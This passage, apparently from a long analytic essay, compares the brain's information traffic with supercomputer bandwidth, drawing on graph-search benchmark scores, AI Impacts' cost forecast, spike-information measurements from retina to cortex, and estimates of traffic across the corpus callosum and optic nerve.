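Even so, the server almost certainly did not follow every edge. Identifying one of 67 million nodes takes 26 bits, so following 1,845 billion edges per second would mean reading about 6 terabytes per second from memory, nearly twice an H100's memory bandwidth. The server uses ordinary Intel processors, which have far less bandwidth. It must have skipped most of the edges or stored them very compactly.

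Other entries show lower scores on larger graphs. An IBM server with a P100, an older NVIDIA GPU, scored 204 billion TEPS at scale 26 but 42 billion at scale 30, probably because the larger graph no longer fitted in the GPU's own memory. The drop was much smaller for a prototype server from China's National University of Defense Technology, which scored 1,166 billion at scale 27 and, with different software, 1,055 billion at scale 30.

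Spreading a graph over many servers reduces efficiency far more. Japan's TSUBAME4.0 used 128 servers with H100s to search a graph of scale 31. It scored 5,362 billion TEPS, about three times as much as Tianhe-HNU, but used 394 kilowatts. That is 14 million TEPS per watt, compared with Tianhe-HNU's 22 billion.

The combined speed of ten servers like Tianhe-HNU would reach the bottom of the brain's range using 830 watts, but each server would be searching a separate graph. Joining the graphs into one would send much of the traffic over a network, and the combined graph would still have only a small fraction as many edges as the brain has synapses.

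### AI Impacts' cost forecast

In 2015 AI Impacts put the price of a billion TEPS at $0.26 per hour. At that price, matching the brain would have cost $4,700 per hour at the bottom of its range and $170,000 at the top. The group guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, and asked when the cost would fall to $100 per hour, so that the hardware could compete with a person paid that much. This would take 4 × log₁₀(cost/100) years, or about seven years for the lower cost and thirteen for the higher, though the group's summary gives fourteen for the higher. If the guess is right, the cost would reach $100 per hour in about 2022 for the bottom of the range and about 2028 for the top.

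The H100 run, at 50 billion TEPS per GPU, provides a check on this. At that rate, it takes 360 H100s to reach the low end of the brain's range (18 trillion TEPS) and 12,800 to reach the high end (640 trillion). To meet the target of $100 per hour, each H100 would have to rent for less than 28 cents an hour at the low end and less than 0.8 cents at the high end. The table shows the cost at three assumed rents.

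| Assumed rent per H100 per hour | 18 trillion TEPS | 640 trillion TEPS | Fall in price per TEPS since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $360 | $12,800 | 13-fold |
| $2 | $720 | $25,600 | 6.5-fold |
| $4 | $1,440 | $51,200 | 3.3-fold |

AI Impacts' growth rate implies that the price would fall about 400-fold by November 2025, to between $12 and $420 per hour. If the rent is $2, the price has actually fallen 6.5-fold, or by a factor of ten every 13 years.

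The cost of electricity alone rules out the higher target on this hardware. TSUBAME4.0 used about 770 watts for each of its H100s, including the rest of the server. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is almost 8 cents per GPU per hour, ten times what the target allows. The lower target leaves about 20 cents an hour after electricity, or about $5,300 over three years, the period AI Impacts used to spread the cost of supercomputers. That would have to cover the GPU and its share of the server and network, but H100s alone have generally sold for several times as much.

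The comparison is imperfect because rent covers electricity, staff and profit as well as hardware. If the 2015 price covered only hardware, the like-for-like price has fallen further than the table shows. The size of the fall also depends on the starting price. By AI Impacts' figures, Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $0.40 per hour for each billion TEPS over three years. At a rent of $2, the price has fallen tenfold between the two record machines, instead of 6.5-fold.

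An entry designed for speed may not be the cheapest way to get TEPS, although NVIDIA claims its run delivered three times as much performance per dollar as a comparable top-ten entry with about 9,000 servers. Newer Rubin GPUs have four times the network bandwidth of H100s. If TEPS grew in proportion, 90 Rubin GPUs would reach the bottom of the range, and each could then rent for up to $1.11 an hour.

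None of this sets a minimum size for the graph, and neither does AI Impacts' price calculation. Ten servers like Tianhe-HNU, at up to $10 an hour each, would nominally meet the lower target even though their graphs would be 170,000 times smaller than the brain's.

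## Measuring how many bits a spike carries

A TEPS figure doesn't include how much information each spike carries. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano gives a figure of about 10 bits per spike for a neuron that fires once per second with millisecond timing. That is close to the maximum under those conditions. Most experiments find 1 to 3.5 bits, partly because much of the variation in when neurons fire is noise.

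### The upper limit

Divide time into slots of length Δt, the precision of the neuron's timing. A neuron that fires *r* times per second has a spike in any given slot with probability p = rΔt. If the slots are independent of one another, the entropy of each slot (its unpredictability, in bits) is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

No other spike train with the same rate and precision is less predictable, so H/Δt is also the most information per second that the axon could carry at that rate. When p is small, this is approximately

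r × log₂(e / (rΔt)) bits per second,

where e is about 2.718. Each spike therefore accounts for log₂(e / (rΔt)) bits.

At 1 spike per second and a precision of 1 millisecond, the formula gives log₂(2,718), or 11.4 bits per second. Christiano gets 10 because he assumes exactly one spike in every second. In a random train, some seconds have no spike and others have two or three, and this uncertainty adds another 1.4 bits.

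At 40 spikes per second, a neuron can carry at most about 240 bits per second, or 6.1 bits per spike. That is only 21 times as much as it can carry at one spike per second.

| Spikes per second | Bits per spike at 10 ms | at 1 ms | at 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

At low firing rates, making spike timing ten times as precise adds only 3.3 bits per spike. Firing a tenth as often adds the same amount, because a rarer event is more informative when it happens.

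### Interval codes and rate codes

The idea of an upper limit goes back to 1952, when MacKay and McCulloch, in *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, compared two ways a neuron might use its spikes. In a binary code, each slot contains a spike or a silence, and the slots can be no shorter than the minimum gap between spikes. With a gap of 1 millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second. In an interval code, the information is in the time since the previous spike. If intervals range evenly from T₁ to T₂, the number of distinguishable intervals is (T₂ − T₁)/Δt and the average interval is (T₁ + T₂)/2, so the code carries

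2 × log₂((T₂ − T₁)/Δt) / (T₁ + T₂) bits per second.

MacKay and McCulloch set Δt at 0.05 milliseconds, based on how little the delay at a synapse varied in experiments. With a minimum interval of 1 millisecond, the best maximum interval is 2 milliseconds, which gives 20 distinguishable intervals, or 4.3 bits per spike. At the resulting 670 spikes per second, the neuron would carry 2,900 bits per second, almost three times as much as with the binary code.

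Neurons can't sustain that rate, so MacKay and McCulloch also considered a sensory fibre firing 50 times a second, with intervals between 4 and 36 milliseconds. That range contains 640 distinguishable intervals, which gives 9.3 bits per spike and just under 500 bits per second. The formula for a random train gives slightly more, 10.1 bits per spike, because it doesn't confine the intervals to a fixed range. *Transmission of information by the axon* later concluded that random (Poisson) firing is better than evenly spread intervals for an interval code.

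MacKay and McCulloch called the question "mainly academic" and thought the brain was unlikely to use either code in its pure form. Other early estimates varied even more. *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters* (2013) found assumed rates ranging from 0.3 to 4,000 bits per second per cell, and attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions about the code.

*A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) calculates separate limits on the information carried by codes that use the timing of spikes and codes that use only their number. The difference is large at low firing rates. If a receiving neuron responds only to the number of spikes in each second, a sender that averages one spike per second can convey at most 2 bits per second, compared with 11.4 if millisecond timing matters. The gap shrinks as the counting window gets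 shorter, since counting spikes in 1-millisecond windows is the same as timing them to the millisecond.

### How experiments separate information from noise

A spike train can be unpredictable without carrying much information. To find out how much of its entropy is noise, experimenters show an animal the same stimulus many times. Variation in the spikes between repeats can't be information about the stimulus, so they subtract the entropy of that variation from the total.

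Suppose a neuron produces four firing patterns equally often during a long film. Its entropy is 2 bits per pattern. If each scene, when repeated, produces either of two patterns with equal probability, the noise entropy is 1 bit. Each pattern then carries the remaining 1 bit about the film.

Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (1998), applied this "direct method" to H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. The fly watched a pattern of vertical stripes that moved randomly to the left and right. The analysis had four steps:

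1. Divide the recording into 3-millisecond slots, write 1 for a spike and 0 for a silence, and treat a run of slots as a "word". Ten slots make a 30-millisecond word.
2. Count how often each word occurs during a long, varied stimulus, and calculate the total entropy from these frequencies.
3. Repeat one stretch of the stimulus. At each moment in it, count the words that occur across the repeats and calculate their entropy. The average over all moments is the noise entropy.
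4. Subtract the noise entropy from the total. Do this for words of different lengths and extrapolate to very long ones, to allow for patterns that extend beyond a single word.

H1's total entropy was 157 bits per second. About half of that, 78 bits per second or 1.8 bits per spike, was information about the motion. When Strong and colleagues shortened the slots from 800 milliseconds to 2, the entropy rose about 40-fold and the information rose roughly in proportion. If the fine timing had been only noise, the information would have stopped rising.

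Some of the information is in combinations of spikes. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* found that a single H1 spike alone carried 1.53 bits. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would carry about 56 bits per second. The whole train carried 75, about a third more, because the intervals between spikes also conveyed information.

### Errors from short recordings

The direct method needs a lot of data because the number of possible words grows quickly with their length. A neuron firing 40 times a second, recorded in 3-millisecond slots, can have up to 17.8 bits of entropy in a tenth of a second. That corresponds to more than 200,000 likely words, and seeing each of them once would take over five hours.

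With too few samples, an experimenter misses many of the rarer words and underestimates the entropy. The problem is usually worse for the noise entropy, because each moment of the stimulus provides only one word per repeat. With 60 repeats, the estimate can't exceed log₂(60), or about 5.9 bits. If the true noise entropy were 8 bits, at least 2 bits of noise would be counted as information, unless the total entropy was also underestimated.

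To guard against errors from limited data, Strong and colleagues calculated the entropy from different fractions of their recording and extrapolated to an infinite one. They also calculated a lower bound on the entropy from how often two randomly chosen words were identical, which requires much less data. The two methods agreed to within 10 to 15% until the words were about 100 milliseconds long, when the extrapolated estimate fell below the lower bound and became unusable.

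A later paper, also titled *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, tested a better entropy estimator on H1 while the fly rotated outdoors among bushes, with movements typical of natural flight. Under those conditions spike timing is precise to a millisecond or less, so useful words have 10 to 30 slots or more. The estimator worked well for entropies up to about 12 bits.

Kühn, Mahuas and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics*, estimated the information rate from spike counts in single time slots, then added corrections for correlations over time. In tests on simulated neurons, the method needed only a few tens of repeats. In recordings from rat retinas, it gave 5 to 20 bits per second, in line with earlier estimates. At least in the retina, then, sampling errors don't seem to have distorted those earlier estimates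 much.

Papers also use "bits per spike" for quantities other than transmitted information. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates information with neural networks, reports values from about 0.05 to over 2 bits per spike for individual neurons, but uses them to check how well its model fits the recordings.

### Measurements from retina to cortex

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured seven types of guinea pig retinal cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. They showed each retina films of natural scenes 60 to 100 times, with motion that imitated movements of the eyes, the body and objects. With 5-millisecond slots, the average information rate was 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the cell type. Cells with the lowest firing rates carried about 3.5 bits per spike, and those with the highest carried about 1.

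Koch and colleagues compared these rates with the upper limit above. On average, the cells conveyed 26% of the information they could have carried at their firing rates. Noise took up 65%, and correlations between a cell's own spikes took up the other 9%. The share conveyed was similar for all the cell types, although they fired very differently. Cells that fired in bursts had more predictable spike trains, but their responses also varied less between repeats, and the two effects balanced out.

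The retina sends visual signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Reinagel and Reid (2000), in *Temporal Coding of Visual Information in the Thalamus*, showed cats a randomly varying stimulus and found that the timing of many spikes was precise to better than a millisecond. The temporal patterns of spikes changed the total information by between −9% and +25%, so in some cells the spikes carried some of the same information. *Encoding of Visual Information by LGN Bursts* found more than 1 bit per spike in the same part of the thalamus when contrast varied the most. A burst carried about three times as much information as a single spike outside a burst, but each spike within the burst carried only about half as much as a spike outside one.

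There is less evidence for the cortex. Strong and colleagues analysed three minutes of data from a motion-sensitive area of monkey cortex and found about 2 bits per spike at a precision of 5 milliseconds. The table lists other measurements from the 1990s. Those labelled "decoded" come from reconstructing the stimulus from the spikes. Reconstruction can lose information but can't create it, so these figures are lower bounds.

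| Neuron | Stimulus | Method | Bits per second | Bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, H1 | Moving stripes | Direct | 78 | 1.8 |
| Guinea pig retina | Natural films | Direct | 6–13 | 1–3.5 |
| Salamander retina | Random spots | Decoded | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Monkey cortex, motion area | Motion | Direct | 12 | 1.5 |
| Cricket, movement sensor | Mechanical motion | Decoded | 294 | 3.2 |
| Frog auditory nerve | Noise | Decoded | 46 | 1.4 |
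| Frog auditory nerve | Frog calls | Decoded | 133 | 7.8 |

The information a spike carries can depend heavily on the stimulus. In the frog's auditory nerve, spikes carried over five times as much information in response to frog calls as to noise, and used about 90% of their capacity. In the retina, however, natural films produced lower information rates than random flicker. Koch and colleagues suggest that the auditory fibres are tuned to a particular kind of sound, whereas the scenes the eye sees are too varied for such narrow tuning.

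### Signals that a repeated stimulus can't reveal

The direct method treats everything that varies between repeats of the stimulus as noise. That is reasonable for a nerve carrying signals from the eye, but a neuron in the cortex may also respond to attention, memory or a planned movement. Suppose a neuron's firing depended entirely on which of two options an animal had decided on, and the animal's decisions had nothing to do with the film it was watching. The direct method would give an information rate of zero, even though the spikes would carry information about the decision that the neurons controlling the animal's movements could use.

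The choice of stimuli also limits how much information an experiment can measure. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice viewing natural images and from the hippocampus of mice running around a circular track. With 32 equally likely stimuli, a perfect response could convey only log₂(32), or 5 bits. A population of 613 neurons came within 1% of this limit. Dividing 5 bits by 613 gives 0.008 bits per neuron. This average is low mostly because there were few stimuli to distinguish and much of the neurons' information about them overlapped, so it doesn't measure how much each neuron carried on its own.

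For the direct method, the true information per spike therefore lies between the measured information and the total entropy, which for H1 are 1.8 and about 3.6 bits per spike. A simulation would need to transmit the full entropy, including the noise, to send an exact copy of a spike train from one processor to another. If it only had to behave like the brain, it could send less by leaving out some of the noise or generating it at the receiving end.

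### What reaches the next neuron

Spikes can lose information before they reach a synapse, because the channels in an axon's membrane open and close partly at random. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* modelled this effect in an axon 0.2 micrometres thick. In the model, each spike carried about 3.5 bits where it started and about 2.6 bits after travelling 2 millimetres. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, so nearly all of the loss came from changes in timing. Most axons in the cortex are somewhat thicker (0.3 micrometres on average, by Lennie's figures) and probably lose less over the same distance.

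Unreliable synapses lose far more. If a synapse transmits each spike with probability *q*, and the spikes are otherwise random, the information that gets across in each time slot is

H(pq) − p × H(q),

where H is the entropy formula above. The first term is the entropy of the spikes that get through, and the second is the part of it that comes from the synapse's own randomness. At 1 spike per second and millisecond precision:

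| Chance of transmission | Bits received per spike sent | Share of the original 11.4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 | 76% |
| 50% | 5.2 | 46% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 18% |

Synaptic failures reduce the information crossing a synapse by slightly more than the failure rate, because the receiving neuron can't distinguish a failed transmission from a silence. If half of all transmissions fail, as Lennie assumes, an average synapse would lose slightly more than half its information. The failures would hardly reduce the information leaving the neuron, since each spike reaches thousands of synapses and they don't all fail together. If one neuron has five synapses onto another and each fails independently half the time, only about 3% of spikes will fail at all five.

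Cells in the visual thalamus fire much less often than the retinal cells that drive them, but the retinal spikes they relay carry more visual information than the ones they don't. Timing errors also build up along a chain of neurons. MacKay and McCulloch expected precision to fall with the square root of the number of links, so after ten links timing would be about three times less precise and each spike would carry 1.7 fewer bits.

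Finally, the information from different neurons can't just be added up. Two neurons that respond to the same part of an image partly duplicate each other, so together they carry less than the sum of what each carries alone. But combinations of neurons can also carry extra information. For pairs of thalamic cells that often fired together, taking the coincident spikes into account increased the information by about 20%. The information carried by the 613 mouse neurons clearly overlapped a lot, at least about the 32 stimuli, so a total based on bits per spike probably overestimates the distinct information the brain moves. A computer could exploit the overlap only if it compressed the signals of many neurons together before sending them.

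### Axon diameter and the cost per bit

Since bits per spike fall as the firing rate rises, a neuron has to more than double its firing rate to double its information rate. Koch and colleagues illustrated this with three bundles of axons. Each bundle carries 300 bits per second, and its cells use about 30% of their capacity.

| Spikes per second per axon | Bits per spike | Axons needed | Spikes per second in the bundle |
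|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 35 | 140 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 21 | 170 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 7 | 270 |

The bundle of slow axons uses about half as many spikes as the bundle of fast ones. But it has five times as many axons, and in Lennie's energy budget for the neocortex, maintaining neurons' resting voltages uses about twice as much energy as pumping ions back after spikes. Whether the slow bundle saves energy overall depends on how thin its axons can be.

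*How the Optic Nerve Allocates Space, Energy Capacity, and Information* (Perge, Koch and colleagues, 2009) found that most axons in the optic nerve are thin. The most common diameter was 0.7 micrometres, near the lower limit set by noise in the ion channels, and the distribution of diameters matched the distribution of firing rates. *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?* (Perge, Niven and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 16 groups of fibres in five species, from guinea pigs to octopuses. In the nine groups with estimated firing rates, diameter rose roughly in line with the rate.

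An axon's volume and energy capacity both grow with the square of its diameter. The survey estimated energy capacity from the volume of mitochondria, which produce ATP. If doubling the information rate requires more than doubling the firing rate, and the diameter grows in proportion to the firing rate, the axon's volume and energy use more than quadruple.

The table combines diameters and approximate firing rates from the survey with the assumption that all these axons use 30% of their capacity at a precision of 5 milliseconds, as in Koch and colleagues' example.

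| Axon | Mean diameter (μm) | Spikes per second | Estimated bits per second | Bits per second per μm² of cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fibre, cerebellum | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Optic nerve | 0.88 | 10 | 17 | 28 |
| Purkinje cell, cerebellum | 1.63 | 40 | 43 | 21 |
| Vestibular nerve (balance) | 2.88 | 70 | 56 | 9 |

By this estimate, the thinnest axons carry about eight times as much information for their size as the thickest. The difference in energy per bit may be even larger. Perge and colleagues calculate that a Purkinje axon uses about 440 times as much energy as a parallel fibre. If it carries 29 times as much information, it uses about 15 times as much energy per bit. They have no explanation for why Purkinje axons contain so many mitochondria, so some of that difference may have nothing to do with information. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information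 Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (2007) notes that spikes from fast-firing cells in the retina each carry less information and, because the cells are larger, use more energy.

The usual explanation for thick axons is that they conduct faster. Perge and colleagues accept this for long nerves and escape reflexes, but in the optic nerve the full range of diameters changes the travel time by only a few milliseconds. The thickest axons in the survey, from the balance organs, are only about 5 to 7 millimetres long. Information rate doesn't fully explain axon thickness either. In cats, one type of retinal cell has a much thicker axon than another with a similar information rate, apparently because it supplies more synapses. Most of the firing rates also come from separate experiments, few of which recorded natural behaviour.

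The survey gives some indirect support to the low firing rates that Lennie's energy budget implies for the cortex. Smell receptors have axons about 0.28 micrometres thick, close to his average for cortical axons, and in rats the receptors fire about once a second or less when no odour is present.

### A range for cortical axons

The measurements in monkey cortex come from neurons that were responding strongly to motion. These neurons carried 12 bits per second at 1.5 bits per spike, so they fired about 8 times a second, far more often than the cortical average. Each spike can carry more information when spikes are rarer, so 1.5 to 2 bits per spike is probably too low for a typical cortical neuron.

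One adjustment is to assume that cortical neurons use the same fraction of their capacity as retinal cells, 26%. At 8 spikes per second and a precision of 5 milliseconds, that is 1.6 bits per spike, close to the 1.5 measured in the monkeys. At the lower rates typical of the cortex, the same assumption gives 2 to 3 bits per spike. A more generous estimate combines H1's efficiency of about 50% with millisecond precision.

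| Assumption | Bits per spike at 1 spike/s | At 0.16 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of capacity, 5 ms precision | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 50% of capacity, 1 ms precision | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Full entropy, 1 ms precision | 11.4 | 14.1 |

A cortical spike therefore plausibly carries 1 to 7 bits as it leaves the neuron, with 2 to 3 bits the best guess. The upper end is well above the best guess because the experiments miss internally generated signals and nobody has measured a representative sample of cortical neurons at their normal firing rates. At a single synapse, conduction noise and a 50% failure rate would reduce the 2 to 3 bits to about 1.

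Christiano's estimate of 10 bits per spike is too high as a measure of the information a spike carries, probably by a factor of three to five. It is slightly too low for a computer that has to reproduce every spike to the nearest millisecond, which would need 11 to 14 bits per spike, not counting any label to identify the sender.

The firing rate still matters more than the bits per spike, but the errors in the two partly offset each other. Under the 26% assumption, lowering the rate from 1 spike per second to 0.16 reduces the number of spikes 6.3-fold but the information only 4.8-fold, from 2.4 bits per second to 0.5.

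## Adding up the brain's traffic by distance

On Christiano's assumptions, 86 billion neurons each fire 1 spike per second and each spike carries 10 bits, so the brain's source traffic is 8.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second, or about 10¹¹ bytes. Dividing AI Impacts' synapse count among 86 billion neurons implies that each spike reaches 2,100 to 3,700 synapses, which makes delivered traffic 2 to 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Most of this travels a short distance. Connections that span the brain carry perhaps a hundredth of the source traffic, and the main link between the hemispheres carries about a thousandth.

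### Whole-brain totals

The table shows how the totals change with other inputs. The lower firing rate, 0.29 spikes per second, is AI Impacts' energy-based average for the whole brain. "Exact timing" counts everything needed to reproduce each spike to the nearest millisecond, including noise. "Information only" is the total if neurons use 26% of their capacity at a precision of 5 milliseconds, as retinal cells do.

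| Assumption | Spikes per second | Bits per spike | Source traffic (GB/s) | Delivered traffic (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 | 10 | 108 | 225–400 |
| Exact timing | 1 | 11.4 | 123 | 257–456 |
| Exact timing | 0.29 | 13.2 | 41 | 86–153 |
| Information only | 1 | 2.4 | 26 | 54–96 |
| Information only | 0.29 | 2.8 | 9 | 18–33 |

The lowest total in the table is a twelfth of Christiano's. Source traffic is the relevant measure for recording every spike or sizing a computer's links, while delivered traffic is relevant to estimating a simulation's work at synapses.

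At 1 spike per second, the brain makes 180 to 320 trillion traversals and delivers 225 to 400 trillion bytes per second. The numbers are close because each traversal carries 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes. Christiano's estimate and the TEPS estimate therefore agree once fan-out is included, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because both use similar counts of cells and spikes.

In a computer, each traversal means reading the strength of a synapse from memory. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite an estimate of 5 bits per synapse. At that size, the whole brain's synapses would take up 110 to 200 terabytes. At 1 spike per second, a simulation would read each strength about once a second. A Rubin GPU can read its entire memory 67 times a second, so a cluster of them would run out of space for the synapses well before it ran out of bandwidth to read them. The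 margin is smaller in practice, because spikes arrive at scattered synapses and memory chips fetch scattered data much more slowly than continuous blocks.

### Short and long distances

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano estimates long-distance traffic across the brain at 10⁹ bytes per second, and short-distance traffic, where each neuron could reach about 10 million others nearby, at 10¹¹ bytes per second. He expects more traffic over very short distances but gives no number. According to the notes, he used estimates of the total length of axons and dendrites. His steps aren't shown, but both figures can be reconstructed.

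The short-distance figure equals the whole brain's source traffic, which makes sense if nearly every neuron has targets close by. Zheng and Meister describe modules of visual cortex of about 100,000 neurons, each covering half a square millimetre, so 10 million neurons would cover a patch about 7 millimetres across. On Christiano's assumptions, the patch produces 100 megabits per second, about as much as a home internet connection carries. Each neuron in the patch synapses onto fewer than one in 2,000 of the others.

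To estimate long-distance traffic, we can divide the total length of the brain's long fibres by their average length to get the number of fibres. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that the brain has more than 100,000 kilometres of interconnections. Lennie's figures for axons inside the grey matter come to almost 20 times as much, so the 100,000 kilometres probably refers to the long fibres of the white matter. If these average 10 centimetres, there are about a billion of them. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes, per second, which is close to Christiano's figure.

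An average of 5 centimetres would double the result. A billion fibres would also mean that at most one neocortical neuron in 20 has a long-distance axon. If more neurons than that send axons into the white matter, the average fibre must be shorter, and more of the traffic covers medium distances that Christiano's two categories leave out.

### The link between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is the band of axons that joins the left and right halves of the cortex. Christiano counts roughly 100 million axons in it. At 10 bits per second each, they carry a gigabit, or 125 megabytes, per second. Anatomy textbooks usually give about 200 million axons, which would double the rate.

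The callosum is the brain's closest equivalent to the cut that defines a supercomputer's bisection bandwidth. The match isn't exact, since smaller bundles also connect the two sides, and another way of dividing the brain into equal halves might cut fewer axons. Dongarra gives LineShine's bisection bandwidth as at least 3.5 petabits per second, or 3.5 million times Christiano's figure for the callosum.

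That ratio compares a machine's capacity with a brain's traffic. The next table shows other ways of counting, and all but the last use 10⁸ axons.

| What crosses between the halves | Bits per second | LineShine's bandwidth as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, at 0.16 spikes per second | 5 × 10⁷ | 70 million |
| Christiano's 10 bits per axon per second | 10⁹ | 3.5 million |
| One spike per axon per second, each with a 27-bit label | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 1.3 million |
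| The callosum's capacity, at 1,000 bits per axon per second | 10¹¹ | 35,000 |
| Spikes from all 86 billion neurons, with 37-bit labels | 3.2 × 10¹² | 1,100 |

The third row is the most relevant to a simulation that puts one hemisphere on each half of the machine. Identifying which of 10⁸ axons fired takes 27 bits. If the computer sends spikes every millisecond, they need no separate timestamp, because the time of sending shows when they occurred. A single LineShine node's network connection can carry 1.6 terabits per second, about 600 times this traffic.

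The last row shows the traffic if a programmer scatters the neurons at random instead of following the brain's layout. Almost every neuron would then have targets in both halves of the machine, so all of its spikes would have to cross the middle. The traffic would be over a thousand times that in the third row. LineShine's total bandwidth would still be enough, but only if the traffic were spread evenly over its links.

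Traffic through the callosum fits Rent's rule. If half of the callosum's axons run in each direction, each hemisphere's 10 billion neocortical neurons send 50 million axons to the other side. Assuming one axon per neuron, the Rent exponent is 0.77, above the 2/3 expected if neurons connected only to their neighbours. This is a rough check on one boundary, and it omits the axons that leave the hemisphere by other routes.

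Whether bandwidth falls more steeply with distance in the brain than in a computer depends on what counts as local. The brain's source traffic is about 860 times the traffic through the callosum, while LineShine's processors can read 400 times as much data from their fast memory as can cross the middle of the machine. Those ratios differ by only about a factor of two. But reading from memory is more like delivering spikes to synapses than like source traffic, and the brain's delivered traffic is 2 to 3 million times the traffic through the callosum.

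### From the eye to the brain

The optic nerve is a better-understood link because experimenters can control what the eye sees. In Koch and colleagues' recordings, each guinea pig retinal cell conveyed 6 to 13 bits per second. If human cells are similar, the million axons in one optic nerve carry about 6 to 13 megabits per second, or roughly a megabyte.

Zheng and Meister estimate 100 megabits per second "or less" for the same nerve. They assume that the axons fire 50 spikes per second in response to strong stimuli and that each spike carries 2 bits. They were estimating capacity, whereas Koch and colleagues measured responses to natural films. Their figure is probably too high even for capacity, because each spike tends to carry less information when a neuron fires fast.

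The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye could supply far more. A cone, the type of cell used in daylight, signals with a continuously varying voltage instead of spikes. Zheng and Meister put the range of that voltage at about 100 millivolts and its noise at about 1 millivolt. They then use Shannon's formula for a noisy channel:

capacity ≈ bandwidth × log₂(signal power / noise power).

Power grows with the square of voltage, so the power ratio is 100², or 10,000, which has a base-2 logarithm of 13.3. A cone's voltage can change about 20 times a second, which gives 20 × 13.3, or about 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye could therefore send 1.6 gigabits per second, at least 16 times as much as the optic nerve. Circuits in the retina discard or compress the rest before it reaches the brain.

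The callosum has 100 times as many axons as one optic nerve but probably doesn't carry 100 times as much information. If each axon carries 0.5 to 2.4 bits per second, like a typical cortical neuron, the callosum carries 50 to 240 megabits per second, which is 2 to 20 times what the two eyes send together.

### Signals other than spikes

Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread through the tissue and adjust many synapses at once. Zheng and Meister give the example of dopamine, whose concentration alters electrical synapses throughout the retina over minutes. A single variable that changes this slowly carries very little information, though it can have large effects.

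Such chemicals carry little information, even under generous assumptions. Suppose that 100 of them each had an independent concentration in every cubic millimetre of a 1.2-litre brain, and that each concentration could change to any of 100 levels once a minute. Together they would carry 13 megabits per second, about as much as one optic nerve.

Glia might carry more because there are so many of them. If 100 billion glial cells each sent one bit every ten seconds, the total would be 10 gigabits per second. That is about 1% of the source traffic on Christiano's assumptions, but 14% of the lowest total in the first table, so the amount of traffic alone isn't a reason to ignore glia. But their signals pass slowly from cell to cell, which makes them a poor channel between distant regions.

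Electric fields change as fast as the neurons that produce them, so speed doesn't limit their bandwidth. They weaken with distance, though, so they could add to the traffic between neighbouring neurons but would add almost nothing to the traffic between hemispheres. Much of the added traffic would duplicate what the spikes convey, because the fields arise from the same electrical activity that produces spikes and responds to them.

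### Latency in brains and machines

A spike that travels at 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for a thin insulated axon, takes 10 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. Dongarra reports that a message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop. The machine's switches form a tree with four layers, so the longest route passes through seven switches, four on the way up and three on the way down. Even if each switch added a microsecond, the message would cross the machine in under 8 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the time the spike takes to cross the brain.

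These slow axons make a simulation easier. Christiano points out that a program can collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out all its spikes at once, rather than deciding at every moment whether it fires. The neuron's spikes can come back to affect its own inputs, but only after they have had time to travel. A computer could therefore hold spikes bound for the other hemisphere for several milliseconds and send them in large batches. Connections between neighbours have shorter delays, perhaps a millisecond, so their spikes can't be held as long.

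A machine with fast hops can still fall behind if its nodes have to send too many messages. If each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes had to send messages to all the others in each round, sending them one at a time at 1.07 microseconds apiece, the round would take 24 milliseconds. Real machines send many messages at the same time, but the number of messages can still matter more than their size or the distance they travel.

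Brains have had to deal with latency too. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a puzzle about brain rhythms, the regular waves of activity that help coordinate distant regions. Mammalian brains range several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies. A brain with 5,000 times the volume is about 17 times as long, so signals should take about 17 times as long to cross it.

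Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, whose work Jiang cites, suggest that a small population of thick, fast axons makes up the difference. The population has to be small because thick axons take up so much space. Speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so an axon that conducts 17 times as fast has about 290 times the cross-sectional area. The same space could hold about 290 thin axons, which would carry far more information but deliver it later. Buzsáki has also proposed that timing matters so much because muscle proteins work at similar speeds in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within similar windows of time, whatever the size of the brain.

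### The 10 bits per second of human behaviour

Zheng and Meister's main result is that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, far less than any of these totals. They define the rate much as the direct method does for neurons, but with a person's possible actions in place of spike patterns. The task determines which differences between actions count. For a typist, hitting a different key is a different action, while hitting the same key slightly harder is noise.

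An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so at 5 characters per word, this rate is about 10 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) reports that the 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which works out to about 4 bits per second.

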